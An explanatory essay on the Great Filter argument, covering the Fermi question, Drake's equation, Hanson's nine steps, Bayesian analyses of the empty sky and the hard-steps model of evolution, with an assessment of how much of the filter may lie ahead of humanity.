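# The Great Filter as a Threat Model for Humanity: Expansion, Self-Destruction and the Small Minority

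## What the great filter is

The great filter is the combined improbability of all the steps from dead matter to a lasting civilisation that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay whose first version dates from 1996. The visible universe holds an enormous number of stars, and life on at least one planet went from single cells to rockets, yet astronomers have found no trace of anyone else's engineering. Hanson inferred that something stops nearly all matter from giving rise to a lasting, visibly expanding civilisation. The obstacle may have been an early step, such as the origin of life, that humanity's ancestors got past by luck, or part of it may still lie ahead.

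### Fermi's question and Drake's equation

The puzzle goes back to a lunch in the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On the way there, the physicist Enrico Fermi and three colleagues, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Herbert York, talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that showed little green men stealing the city's missing rubbish bins. Later, at the table, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones reconstructed the scene in *Where Is Everybody?* from letters the three colleagues sent him in 1984 and 1985, and worked out the year from the cartoon, which appeared that May.

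The companions disagreed about what came next. Teller thought that little more was said. York remembered Fermi estimating several things: the chance of an Earth-like planet, the chance of life on it, the chance of humans given life, and the likely duration of high technology. By York's account, Fermi concluded that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over, then offered reasons why none had. Interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it. York told Jones that he was hazy about these last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. Fermi may therefore have suggested that civilisations end before they can travel between stars, but the only evidence is York's uncertain memory, more than thirty years after the conversation.

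In November 1961 eleven scientists met at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, to discuss intelligent life beyond Earth. Frank Drake, a young radio astronomer, had convened them, and Nadia Drake, in *The Drake Equation*, traces her father's famous formula to his need to organise that meeting. It multiplies much the same quantities that York remembered from the lunch:

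N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are able and willing to communicate across interstellar distances at any one time. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who was at Green Bank, worked through the terms two years later in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). The values in the table come from that paper.

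| Term | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| R | new stars per year, averaged over the Galaxy's life | 10 |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
| ne | planets per system that suit the origin of life | 1 |
| fl | fraction of those planets on which life begins | 1 |
| fi | fraction of living planets on which tool-using intelligence arises | 0.1 |
| fc | fraction of those that produce an advanced technical civilisation | 0.1 |
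| L | average lifetime of such a civilisation, in years | 10 million |

The first six values multiply to one tenth, so N is a tenth of L. The estimate then depends on how long civilisations last, and Sagan observed that there was not even one example from which to judge this. He considered two extremes. A civilisation might destroy itself within a century of learning to communicate, in which case the Galaxy holds fewer than ten at a time. Or it might learn to live with itself, after which he thought self-destruction unlikely, and survive for more than 100 million years. The Galaxy would then hold more than ten million. Sagan wrote of a "sober possibility" that L for Earth would be measured in decades.

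Sagan reached his average lifetime of ten million years by assuming that at least a few per cent of civilisations escape self-destruction, natural catastrophe and loss of interest. Those few last so long that they dominate the average, so the Galaxy could have a million civilisations even if more than nine in ten of all that ever arise end early. Drake's initial estimate of L was 10,000 years, according to Vakoch, Dowd and Drake (2015), in *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L*. With Sagan's other values, that would leave about a thousand civilisations in the Galaxy.

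Other astronomers of the decade were gloomier. Sagan objected to the "very pessimistic" estimates of L by the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who expected advice on avoiding self-destruction to be among the first things civilisations told one another. Sagan also roughly doubled the length of a book by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii to produce Shklovskii and Sagan's *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) credits von Hoerner, Shklovskii and Sagan with recognising early that the equation's precision depended mainly on L, whose value was uncertain over several powers of ten. Sagan plainly had the bomb in mind when he speculated that luckier worlds might establish planetary government before they developed weapons of mass destruction.

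A decade later, von Hoerner (1973) framed Fermi's question as an astronomical one in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, asking why telescopes show no sign of stellar engineering. He listed self-destruction among four crises that technology brings on, alongside overpopulation, genetic degeneration and stagnation. New weapon systems replace old ones about every seven years, he argued, and if each changeover carries a ten per cent chance of war, war becomes more likely than not after 46 years. But he preferred a different explanation for the lack of signs. He suspected that crises push the survivors into strict stabilisation and towards interests other than technology, until they have no appetite for great enterprises. A galaxy of such survivors would look as empty as one in which every civilisation had destroyed itself.

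### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson moved the argument from communication to expansion. Drake's equation estimates the number of civilisations sending detectable signals at one time, and a short signalling lifetime (L) is enough to keep that number low. A civilisation that has spread among the stars is much harder to end. Hanson argued that once its settlements are too widely spread for any single disaster to reach them all, colonists from elsewhere will resettle any place a disaster empties, and only another expanding civilisation of similar power could halt the process. If civilisations fail, most must therefore fail before they spread that widely.

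Michael Hart argued in 1975 that migrants could fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with its age. Hanson added a reason from evolution and economics to expect that some would expand. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could exploit, and only a few members of a species need to try a new one. Groups that spread then outnumber those that stay. Hanson estimated that humanity's descendants have a better than one in a thousand chance of starting an expansion across the Galaxy within the next million years.

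Such an expansion should be visible, meaning that its settlements or engineering would be large enough for astronomers elsewhere to notice. Hanson's examples include swarms of solar collectors, which would alter the light of the star they surround, and the dismantling of whole stars. Astronomers have found nothing like this in the Solar System, among the nearby stars or in other galaxies, and ordinary physics explains well what telescopes do show. This absence of any observed sign of civilisations beyond Earth is called the great silence, a phrase Hanson took from an article by David Brin.

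He then laid out the path from a lifeless star system to an expanding civilisation in nine steps, with the caution that the list was incomplete:

1. A suitable star system, with organic material
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Animals with large brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
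9. A "colonization explosion"

Humanity is at step eight. Biologists had offered plausible accounts of every earlier step, none of which made a step look especially hard. Those Hanson called technological optimists had offered a plausible account of how economic growth and better spacecraft would take humanity to step nine. If all these accounts were right, expansion by other civilizations would be visible across the sky. Hanson concluded that at least one account is wrong and that at least one step is far harder than it looks. The easier it was to reach step eight, the lower humanity's chances of reaching step nine.

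### Past filter, future filter and filter size

The past filter is the part of the great filter that lies before humanity's present stage, and the future filter is the part that lies after it. Filter size measures how strongly a step filters, in powers of ten. A step that one candidate in a hundred passes has size two, and a step that one in a million passes has size six. The chances of passing each step multiply, so the sizes add. Hanson used a figure of about 10²² stars in the visible universe. If none of them has produced an expansion that reached us, the whole filter has a size of roughly 22 or more.

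Hanson thought that most of this probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, because he considered those steps the least understood. He was impatient with astronomers who put it in human nature instead. Sagan and William Newman had claimed in 1983 that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or shed their aggression completely. Hanson replied that such a theory would have to hold very reliably to account for much of the filter, that its proponents gave no reason to expect this, and that it looked more like wishful thinking. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that war or ecological disaster stops all but one in a million worlds at humanity's stage. Even that would be a filter of size six, leaving about sixteen powers of ten to be found elsewhere.

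He used an illustrative sum to show that biology could account for most of the filter. It assumes that a suitable planet had to exist at the start, that evolution then had to get through about nine hard steps, and that humanity still has to avoid ruin at the end. If each of these eleven hurdles has size two, the sizes add up to 22, which is enough to explain the silence. Humanity would then have about a one per cent chance of neither destroying itself soon nor permanently banning colonisation.

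The one per cent figure assumes that the filter is divided equally among the steps. Hanson said that it need not be, and he left open how much of it lies in the last step, so people who repeat the figure as his forecast misread him. On that assumption, ten of the eleven steps are behind us, yet ninety-nine in a hundred civilisations at our stage still fail. The filter is so large that, even if most of it is in the past, a small fraction of it is enough to make failure nearly certain.

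### What failure means

A future filter is a failure to expand, and extinction is only one form of it. Hanson also included a social collapse so severe that nobody recovers enough to try again, and a lasting prohibition on colonisation. A prohibition would need something like a world government with firm control over reproduction, local economic growth and the spread of ideas, since otherwise some group would eventually leave. Von Hoerner's sober, stabilised survivors would also count, as would a civilisation that lives on for a very long time around its own star because travel between stars is impossible in practice. Hanson noted that this last case would leave humanity with good chances of survival; it would also shrink the filter that needs explaining, because fewer distant civilisations could have reached us.

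An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be both an existential catastrophe and part of the future filter. A contented civilisation's choice to stay at home would also be part of the future filter, but whether it was a catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential one thinks lies in space. Hanson argued that even people who prefer stability should worry if humanity will not survive long enough, or be free enough, for any descendant to have a chance of leaving. That seems right for collapse and tyranny, but less convincing for a free society whose members all choose to stay, although Hanson doubted that such unanimity could last.

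So an empty sky alone doesn't show that people will die. We would also need a reason to expect that violent or accidental destruction is what stops civilizations from expanding.

### The threat model

The threat model consists of three claims.

Hanson argues that if the past steps were not hard enough to explain the silence of the sky by themselves, then at least one way we could still fail is much more probable than it otherwise appears. A sufficiently large past filter would remove most of the force of this warning.

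The technologies that let a civilisation expand can also destroy it. The starships in Sagan's 1963 paper ran on nuclear energy, including fusion, and the same physics had already produced the hydrogen bomb. Hanson's colonists were small self-copying machines, which would be dangerous if a civilisation lost control of them at home. If a civilisation must develop such technologies before it can leave home, it will face their dangers while it is still confined there.

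Sotos argues that very few people have so far been able to end civilisation, but that biotechnology could raise their number to thousands or millions. Such a world could be unsafe even if almost everyone in it were careful and peaceful. Hanson's case for expansion also depends on a small minority, since a few willing colonists would be enough to settle the Galaxy even if everyone else stayed at home. The threat model depends on whether a few people would destroy civilisation before a few others could settle the Galaxy.

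## How an empty sky becomes a warning

The argument from an empty sky to a warning has four premises: there are very many sites where a civilisation could begin, some civilisations would expand if they could, their expansion would be visible from Earth, and astronomers have seen no such expansion. If all four are true, there is a great filter, and the strength of the warning depends on how much of it lies ahead of us.

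### The calculation

Let *a* be the chance that a given star gives rise to a civilisation at humanity's present stage, and *b* the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand visibly. Hanson wrote of a "billion trillion" stars in our past universe, which is 10²¹. (Using 10²² would only add one to the filter size.) The expected number of visible expansions is 10²¹ × *a* × *b*. Verendel and Häggström use a product of the same form in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, with planets in place of stars, and define the great filter as the claim that this product is not a very large number.

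If the expected number were ten, and civilisations arose independently of one another, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. If the expected number were one, the chance would be 37 per cent, so seeing none would be unsurprising. *a* × *b* therefore cannot be much above 10⁻²¹.

If *a* is 10⁻²¹, humanity is probably the only civilisation of its kind in view, and *b* can be close to one. But if *a* is 10⁻¹⁰, about a hundred billion civilisations have reached our stage. None of them has visibly expanded, so *b* is at most about 10⁻¹¹. In terms of filter sizes, a past filter of size 10 implies a future filter of size 11 or more.

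The silence only sets an upper limit on the product. If *a* were 10⁻⁴⁰, the sky would be empty whatever the value of *b*, so we could learn nothing about our prospects from it. *b* is a frequency among all civilisations at our stage, and it is humanity's chance only if we have no good reason to think ourselves unusual.

The polemic *Fermi's Paradox* argues that saying aliens "should" be here or be visible if they exist is a subjective judgement and doesn't mean they must be, so their absence refutes nothing. This is a fair objection to presenting the argument as a proof. But the argument needs only probabilities, and the absence of a probable consequence is still evidence. The objection does identify a weakness, because the chances that civilisations would expand and that we would notice them are both judgements.

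The number of habitable planets matters less than one might expect. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, assume that a fifth of all stars have one, which would give the Galaxy some 60 billion. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, apply much stricter conditions and work with about one million. Since *a* is a chance per star, a scarcity of good planets makes *a* smaller and is therefore part of the past filter.

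### Would anyone expand?

The distances between stars may be too great for expansion. Rahvar and Rouhani imagine a single ship that wanders from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light. It would need about 10¹¹ years, several times the age of the universe, to visit a tenth of the Galaxy's stars. With many ships, the minimum falls to about a million years. Expansion therefore depends on settlers or machines that multiply as they go.

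*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collects published estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy. They range from under a million years to ten billion, with most near ten million. The longest is about the age of the Galaxy's disk. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) also notes that simulations of settlement have given conflicting results on whether there is any paradox to explain. But if the typical estimate is right, settlers could travel a hundred times more slowly than it assumes and still have plenty of time.

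*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any civilisation, in which case none would keep it up for long enough to fill the Galaxy. This is a serious objection to fast growth, but it is hard to see why slow growth would exhaust anything. Going from one settled star to a hundred billion takes only about 37 doublings, so a civilisation that took 100 million years over it would double every 2.7 million years. This reply does not apply to a civilisation that repeatedly overshoots its resources and collapses on its home planet.

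Hanson's demand that an explanation be reliable applies to every reason a civilisation might have for staying at home. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even 99 per cent of civilisations annihilating themselves would do little to explain the silence. If a hundred billion civilisations reached our stage, a billion would still be free to expand.

### Would we notice?

Hanson considered several ways settlers could fill a universe that looks dead. Engineering on the scale of stars might be impossible, the best structures might happen to look natural, or astronomers might be wrong about what a natural star looks like. Advanced life might also live on dark matter and leave the stars alone. Sandberg, with Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, has proposed that civilisations might lie dormant, an idea that came up in his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

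Settlement might also be patchy, with the Solar System in a gap or in a nature reserve. Hanson found it easy to believe in a few reserves, but much harder to believe that almost everything we can see is one. Each further reserve yields less information than the last, groups that use their resources would outcompete groups that don't, and somebody would have to keep out poachers. Reserves would also need a policy against broadcasting. By one estimate he cites, the energy of a single star could power an intermittent signal that a civilisation like ours could pick up from anywhere in the visible universe, so one dissenter could defeat the policy.

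These replies work well against explanations that rely on choice, because choices vary, but they are much weaker against explanations that rely on physics. If efficient engineering is inconspicuous for some physical reason, every settler will be hard to see, even without any agreement among them. That would not explain why the Solar System is untouched, but patchy settlement could. I think this combination is the best case against the third premise, though nobody has shown that it is true.

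### What the searches have covered

Radio searches have covered very little. Spahn and Teufl estimate that humanity has been able to listen for about 65 years, and they report no signal apart from a few anomalies that nobody could reproduce. The searches are also limited by range. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that a civilisation like ours could detect another's ordinary emissions from about 60 light years away, and a deliberate message from somewhere between 100 and 4,800. Spahn and Teufl put the range for ordinary emissions at under 10 light years.

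Rahvar and Rouhani draw a stronger conclusion from the same silence. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so they argue that signals from any civilisation that broadcast within the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now. This is wrong for short broadcasts. If a civilisation 10,000 light years away transmitted for a thousand years and stopped 12,000 years ago, its last signal would have passed Earth 2,000 years ago, before radio receivers existed.

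Spahn and Teufl built their model around this problem of timing. Each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. Contact requires a planet to have been in its Space Age when it sent signals that would reach us during our 65 years. With stage durations based on Earth's history and an average Space Age of a thousand years, the chance that we would have heard from anyone is 0.2 per cent within 100 light years and 23 per cent within 500. When Spahn and Teufl drew most of the parameters at random 100,000 times, the median chance of contact stayed below 42 per cent, or below 6 per cent for planets that develop as slowly as Earth.

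All of this concerns signals from home planets, and no civilization in the model ever settles a second world. A radius of 500 light years includes about two million stars, fewer than one in 100,000 of those in the Galaxy. The thin coverage of radio searches is therefore a good explanation for why we have had no message, but it does little to explain why no civilization has visibly reshaped the sky, which is Hanson's question.

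Searches for large-scale engineering reach much further. The Ĝ survey, published in 2015, searched 100,000 galaxies in the infrared for civilisations that capture the light of a whole galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues report that it found no galaxy in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a small subset in which the figure could exceed 50 per cent. It could have missed a civilisation that used less.

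The table shows how strong the warning remains if one trusts only part of the evidence. It assumes that the expected number of expansions among the stars covered is at most one, and that each surveyed galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars.

| Evidence accepted | Stars covered | Limit on *a* × *b* | Limit on *b* if *a* is 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has settled our Galaxy | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 in 100 |
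| The Ĝ survey found no galaxy-wide civilisation | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in a million |
| Nobody has visibly expanded anywhere in view | 10²¹ | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 100 billion |

The last row rests on the natural appearance of galaxies in general and on the argument that fast expansion would have reached us, because no survey has examined 10²¹ stars one by one. Olson and Ord (2021) give a formula for the expansion argument in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*. If civilisations spread between galaxies at nine tenths of the speed of light, nearly three quarters of the expansions that began within our view would already have arrived here. The absence of settlers on Earth is therefore evidence about a region far larger than the Galaxy, although people could only have evolved in a place that settlers had not yet taken.

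### A limit of 5,000 years

Rahvar and Rouhani turn the silence into a limit on how long civilisations last. They shorten Drake's equation to:

N = N_EH × f × L / L_s

N and L are still the number of civilisations and their lifetime. N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, f is the fraction of them that produce a technological civilisation, and L_s is how long a planet can support life. The calculation uses one million for N_EH and five billion years for L_s. The value of L_s is based on Earth, where life began about 3.8 billion years ago and can last at most another 1.3 billion as the Sun brightens. The calculation also sets f to one, which means that every habitable planet produces a technological civilisation once in its history.

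With these values, N is L divided by 5,000. If humanity is now alone in the Galaxy, N should be no more than about one, so L, the typical lifetime, should be no more than about 5,000 years.

The limit depends on every input. It would fall to 500 years with ten million habitable planets and rise to 50,000 with 100,000; both numbers lie within the range that Rahvar and Rouhani consider plausible. The value of f matters most. If one habitable planet in a hundred produces a technological civilisation, the limit is 500,000 years. If one in a million does, the limit is five billion years, which is as long as the planet can support life at all, so the silence no longer restricts how long civilisations last.

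Their case for setting f at one is thin. They cite the organic molecules found in interstellar space, the early start of life on Earth, and a tendency of evolution towards greater complexity, and infer that intelligence and industry will eventually arrive. Earth's example shows only that this can happen, which is not enough to conclude that it happens everywhere.

The 5,000-year limit also follows from the assumption that we are alone, which our failure to detect anyone doesn't establish. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilisations in the Galaxy would need lifetimes of roughly 100,000 years or more to find each other. They accept that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could coexist without ever making contact. Even with f at one, the silence becomes hard to explain only if civilisations last well over 100,000 years.

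They describe the result as a constraint, not a prediction. Actual lifetimes could be much shorter, civilisations might choose not to communicate, or humanity might be early. Quoting 5,000 years as a forecast for humanity leaves out the assumption behind the figure.

### Dissolving the paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the puzzle comes from mishandling uncertainty. People usually put a single best guess into each term of Drake's equation and multiply, which treats every guess as certain. The product may look cautious, but it leaves out the possibility that one or two terms are far smaller than anyone supposed.

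"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine terms are multiplied to get the chance of intelligent life at a star. Each term is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. With the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding it empty would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each term at random from its range and repeats the exercise many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases. The average is still 100 civilisations because a minority of draws produce very crowded galaxies, while half of the draws give an expected number below about nine.

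They applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. First, they gathered dozens of published estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations in the Galaxy. They split these into separate terms and recombined the terms at random. The median result was 100 civilisations, but the results also implied a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

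For the second, they set their own ranges, and the origin of life dominated the result. They treated it as a chance event with some rate per unit of time and per unit volume of suitable chemistry. The time available is uncertain by about three powers of ten and the volume by at least twenty. The rate is uncertain by far more, because the difficulty of assembling a working molecule by chance can grow exponentially with its size. For the rate, they used a bell curve over powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50 and a generous central value of one origin of life per planet. The resulting mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, and the median was 0.32.

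They then asked how various kinds of silence should change these beliefs.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| No permanent settlement near us | 99.6% | 85% |

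"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that our failure to detect other civilisations is mainly evidence that life is rare, and that it gives no grounds for pessimism about humanity's survival. Accounting for that failure cut the paper's median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while its median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by roughly half at most.

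A simplified example shows why. Suppose that *b* is equally likely to be 1 or one in a million, and that *a* lies between 1 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The silence rules out every combination in which *a* × *b* exceeds 10⁻²¹. Most values of *a* are so small that both values of *b* remain possible, and the probability of the gloomy value, one in a million, rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. If biologists had already narrowed *a* to between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²², the same silence would raise it to 88 per cent.

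### How much of the warning is left

Verendel and Häggström reached a compatible result using a general Bayesian analysis, which calculates how evidence should change prior beliefs. They asked whether discovering extraterrestrial life would be bad news for humanity, as Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued. They found that the answer depends critically on the choice of prior, so the warning is conditional on what we already believe about the past steps.

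The reassurance is also conditional. Sandberg and colleagues let their estimate for the origin of life vary over an enormous range, but allowed only two powers of ten for the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable and eight for their lifetime. Evidence mostly changes the least certain beliefs, so their method was bound to attribute the empty sky mainly to past steps. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if the uncertainty in the past terms shrank below seven powers of ten, or if the chance of becoming detectable turned out to be radically uncertain. Anyone who takes a *b* of 10⁻¹¹ seriously already holds the second view. Hanson's doubt that any social failure could be so reliable is a reason to reject that view, but his argument is about societies and can't be settled by observing the sky.

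Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that the 2018 paper left out the fact that humanity exists. A theory that predicts far less than one civilisation in the observable universe makes our existence very unlikely. They reject theories that give our existence less than a 5 per cent chance, which means an expected number of civilisations below 0.051. In their reconstruction of the 2018 model, this cuts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent, but the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy falls only from 48 to 32 per cent.

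Baak and Snoek present this as encouragement to keep searching, but it is less encouraging for our future. They discard the theories in which civilisations are so rare that an empty sky needs no further explanation, and without those theories the silence constrains *b* more tightly. They give no figure for this effect because they left the silence out of their calculation. They also concede that their premise is disputed, since we could not have observed a universe without us.

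Ord, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, worked with Olson on a revision that moves the estimate in the same direction. They applied the Self-Indication Assumption, under which we should favour theories that contain more observers in our situation. If few civilisations expand, more empty space remains in which others like ours can arise, so the rule makes a low *b* more likely. Someone who began by thinking *b* equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent would end up 99 per cent sure of the lower figure. That shift is far larger than anything in the 2018 results, and it depends on the rule being correct.

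## How much of the filter may lie behind us

The silence limits only the product of *a* and *b*, so the best reassurance about the future would be evidence that *a* is tiny, meaning that planets almost never produce a civilisation like ours. The history of life on Earth offers some evidence, but it is hard to use because a planet where evolution never produced intelligent life would have nobody to study its history.

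### A biased sample of one

Any species able to ask how often intelligence arises must come from a planet where it arose, whether one planet in two produces intelligence or one in 10²⁰. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way we came by the evidence guarantees part of what we find. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) uses it to answer people who think it would be an amazing coincidence if the one planet we have studied closely were also the only one with intelligent life. They treat Earth as a random pick from all planets, when it is closer to a random pick from the planets that produced observers.

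So we learn very little from the bare fact that life, complex cells and intelligence all appeared here, though we may learn more from when they appeared.

### Five locks in one hour

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was about five billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's main life of ten billion years. Evolution runs on mutation and selection, while a star's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to be so close. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three possibilities he considered. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is an unexplained coincidence.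 Carter chose the third possibility, that it typically takes far longer. In that case most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, but the few successes have to fit into the time available and will tend to come late.

He attributed the length of the expected wait to a few hard steps. A hard step is one that intelligence requires but that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. An easy step is almost certain to happen in time, so it can be ignored.

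Hanson explained the consequences with a burglar's problem. You have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, and only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. In those rare successes, the average times are:

| Lock | Expected time, in hours | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
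| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, yet in successful attempts both take about a quarter of an hour. Your chance of opening a very hard lock is tiny and practically the same in every minute, so if it does open, it is about equally likely to do so at any moment in the time you have. Making the lock ten times harder cuts the number of successes to a tenth but hardly changes their timing. When several hard locks all open in time, they therefore divide the available time into roughly equal parts, including the part left after the last one opens.

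With *n* hard steps, the chance of having completed them all by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*, and the expected time left is the habitable lifetime divided by *n* + 1. Carter thought that Earth had about five billion years left, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the remainder to about one billion years, which raised the estimated number of steps. Carter revised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Andrew Watson found the best fit with four steps, and David Waltham showed that as many as twelve would be statistically acceptable. Hanson had estimated seven to nine steps from the gaps between major innovations in the fossil record. His spacing of about 0.3 billion years implied that Earth would stay habitable for only about that much longer, which is well below current estimates.

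Hanson and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that the same mathematical model was first used in 1953 to describe how cancer appears. Researchers have since confirmed the power law in the timing of cancers and sometimes use it to infer how many hard mutations a cancer needs. But we have only one planet, while cancer researchers can observe many patients, including those who never develop the disease.

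### What the dates can and cannot show

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues fixed a list of evolutionary steps and estimated how hard each one was, whereas earlier work mostly assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Their fullest version has four steps. They dated the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells with a nucleus to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion, and human intelligence to roughly the present. They put Earth's total habitable period at 5.2 billion years.

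Before looking at the dates, they assumed that each step's expected waiting time was equally likely to fall in any power of ten from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times would predict the actual dates. To correct for observer selection, they divided by the chance that all four steps would happen within Earth's lifetime, since otherwise there would be no observers. The table gives the results.

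| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four steps | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

On these figures, the past filter is probably large enough to leave the observable universe empty even without a future filter. The dates are evidence against quick steps, because a step that typically takes a million years should not have taken a billion. But they can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones, just as the successful burglar can't tell whether a lock typically takes 100 hours to pick or 100 million. The extreme values come from the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and they calculated how low the limit would have to be to change the conclusion. In a model with three steps, a limit of 40 billion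 years would give a 10% probability that a planet's chance of success is better than one in ten.

They consider such a low limit unreasonable because blind search can take almost any length of time. A chain of 300 amino acids that tried its possible shapes at random would need far more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find the right one. Yet real proteins usually fold within seconds, because evolution has selected chains that fold easily. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that no such selection existed before life began, which is a fair point about the first step. But selection was already at work when complex cells and intelligence evolved, and the protein example shows how wrong an estimate can be when it leaves out a route nobody has discovered yet.

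### Steps that waited for oxygen

Mills and colleagues deny that hard steps are needed to explain the late arrival of humans that Carter noted. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer three other explanations for that.

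An evolutionary step may appear to have happened only once because traces of its other origins have vanished. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, much as the ancestor of plants had done more than 900 million years earlier. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had died out in the distant past, nobody would recognise their fossils as a second origin of the plant-like cell. Another explanation is that the first species to acquire an ability fills the niches it opens, so latecomers cannot compete. A step may also destroy the conditions that allowed it. Life probably began under an atmosphere without oxygen, which its descendants then filled with oxygen.

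The late rise of oxygen also gives them a reason for the delay, which Carter had found hard to imagine. The atmosphere held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and reached something like its present level only about 400 million years ago. Complex cells and animals were therefore probably impossible for the first 52 per cent of Earth's history. Humans, who need at least half of today's oxygen to live permanently anywhere, were impossible for the first 91 per cent.

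Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of this idea. They assumed that land vertebrates could not appear until oxygen was high enough, and that intelligence could not appear until there were land vertebrates. This made quick steps much more plausible, but they still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that a planet's chance of producing intelligence is below one in 10¹². An easy step would be expected to happen soon after its window opens, but a hard step could also happen that soon by luck, and only planets that had such luck would have anyone to notice it.

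The environmental account also has a gap. If oxygen set the pace, the coincidence that Carter noticed moves from biology to geology but remains unexplained. Oxygen took more than four billion years to build up on a planet with about one billion habitable years left, and the chemistry of oceans and rocks is no more clearly connected to the Sun's lifetime than mutation is. Mills and colleagues accept that the build-up of oxygen may itself have been unlikely, which would make it a geological hard step. They claim to offer a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not a refutation of it.

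The claim that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model is weak. Hanson inferred the filter from the absence of visible alien civilizations, and that observation holds however life evolved. If intelligent life evolves more easily than the hard-steps model implies, more of the filter would lie ahead of us, which would be bad news for humanity, unless planets with the right starting conditions are extremely rare.

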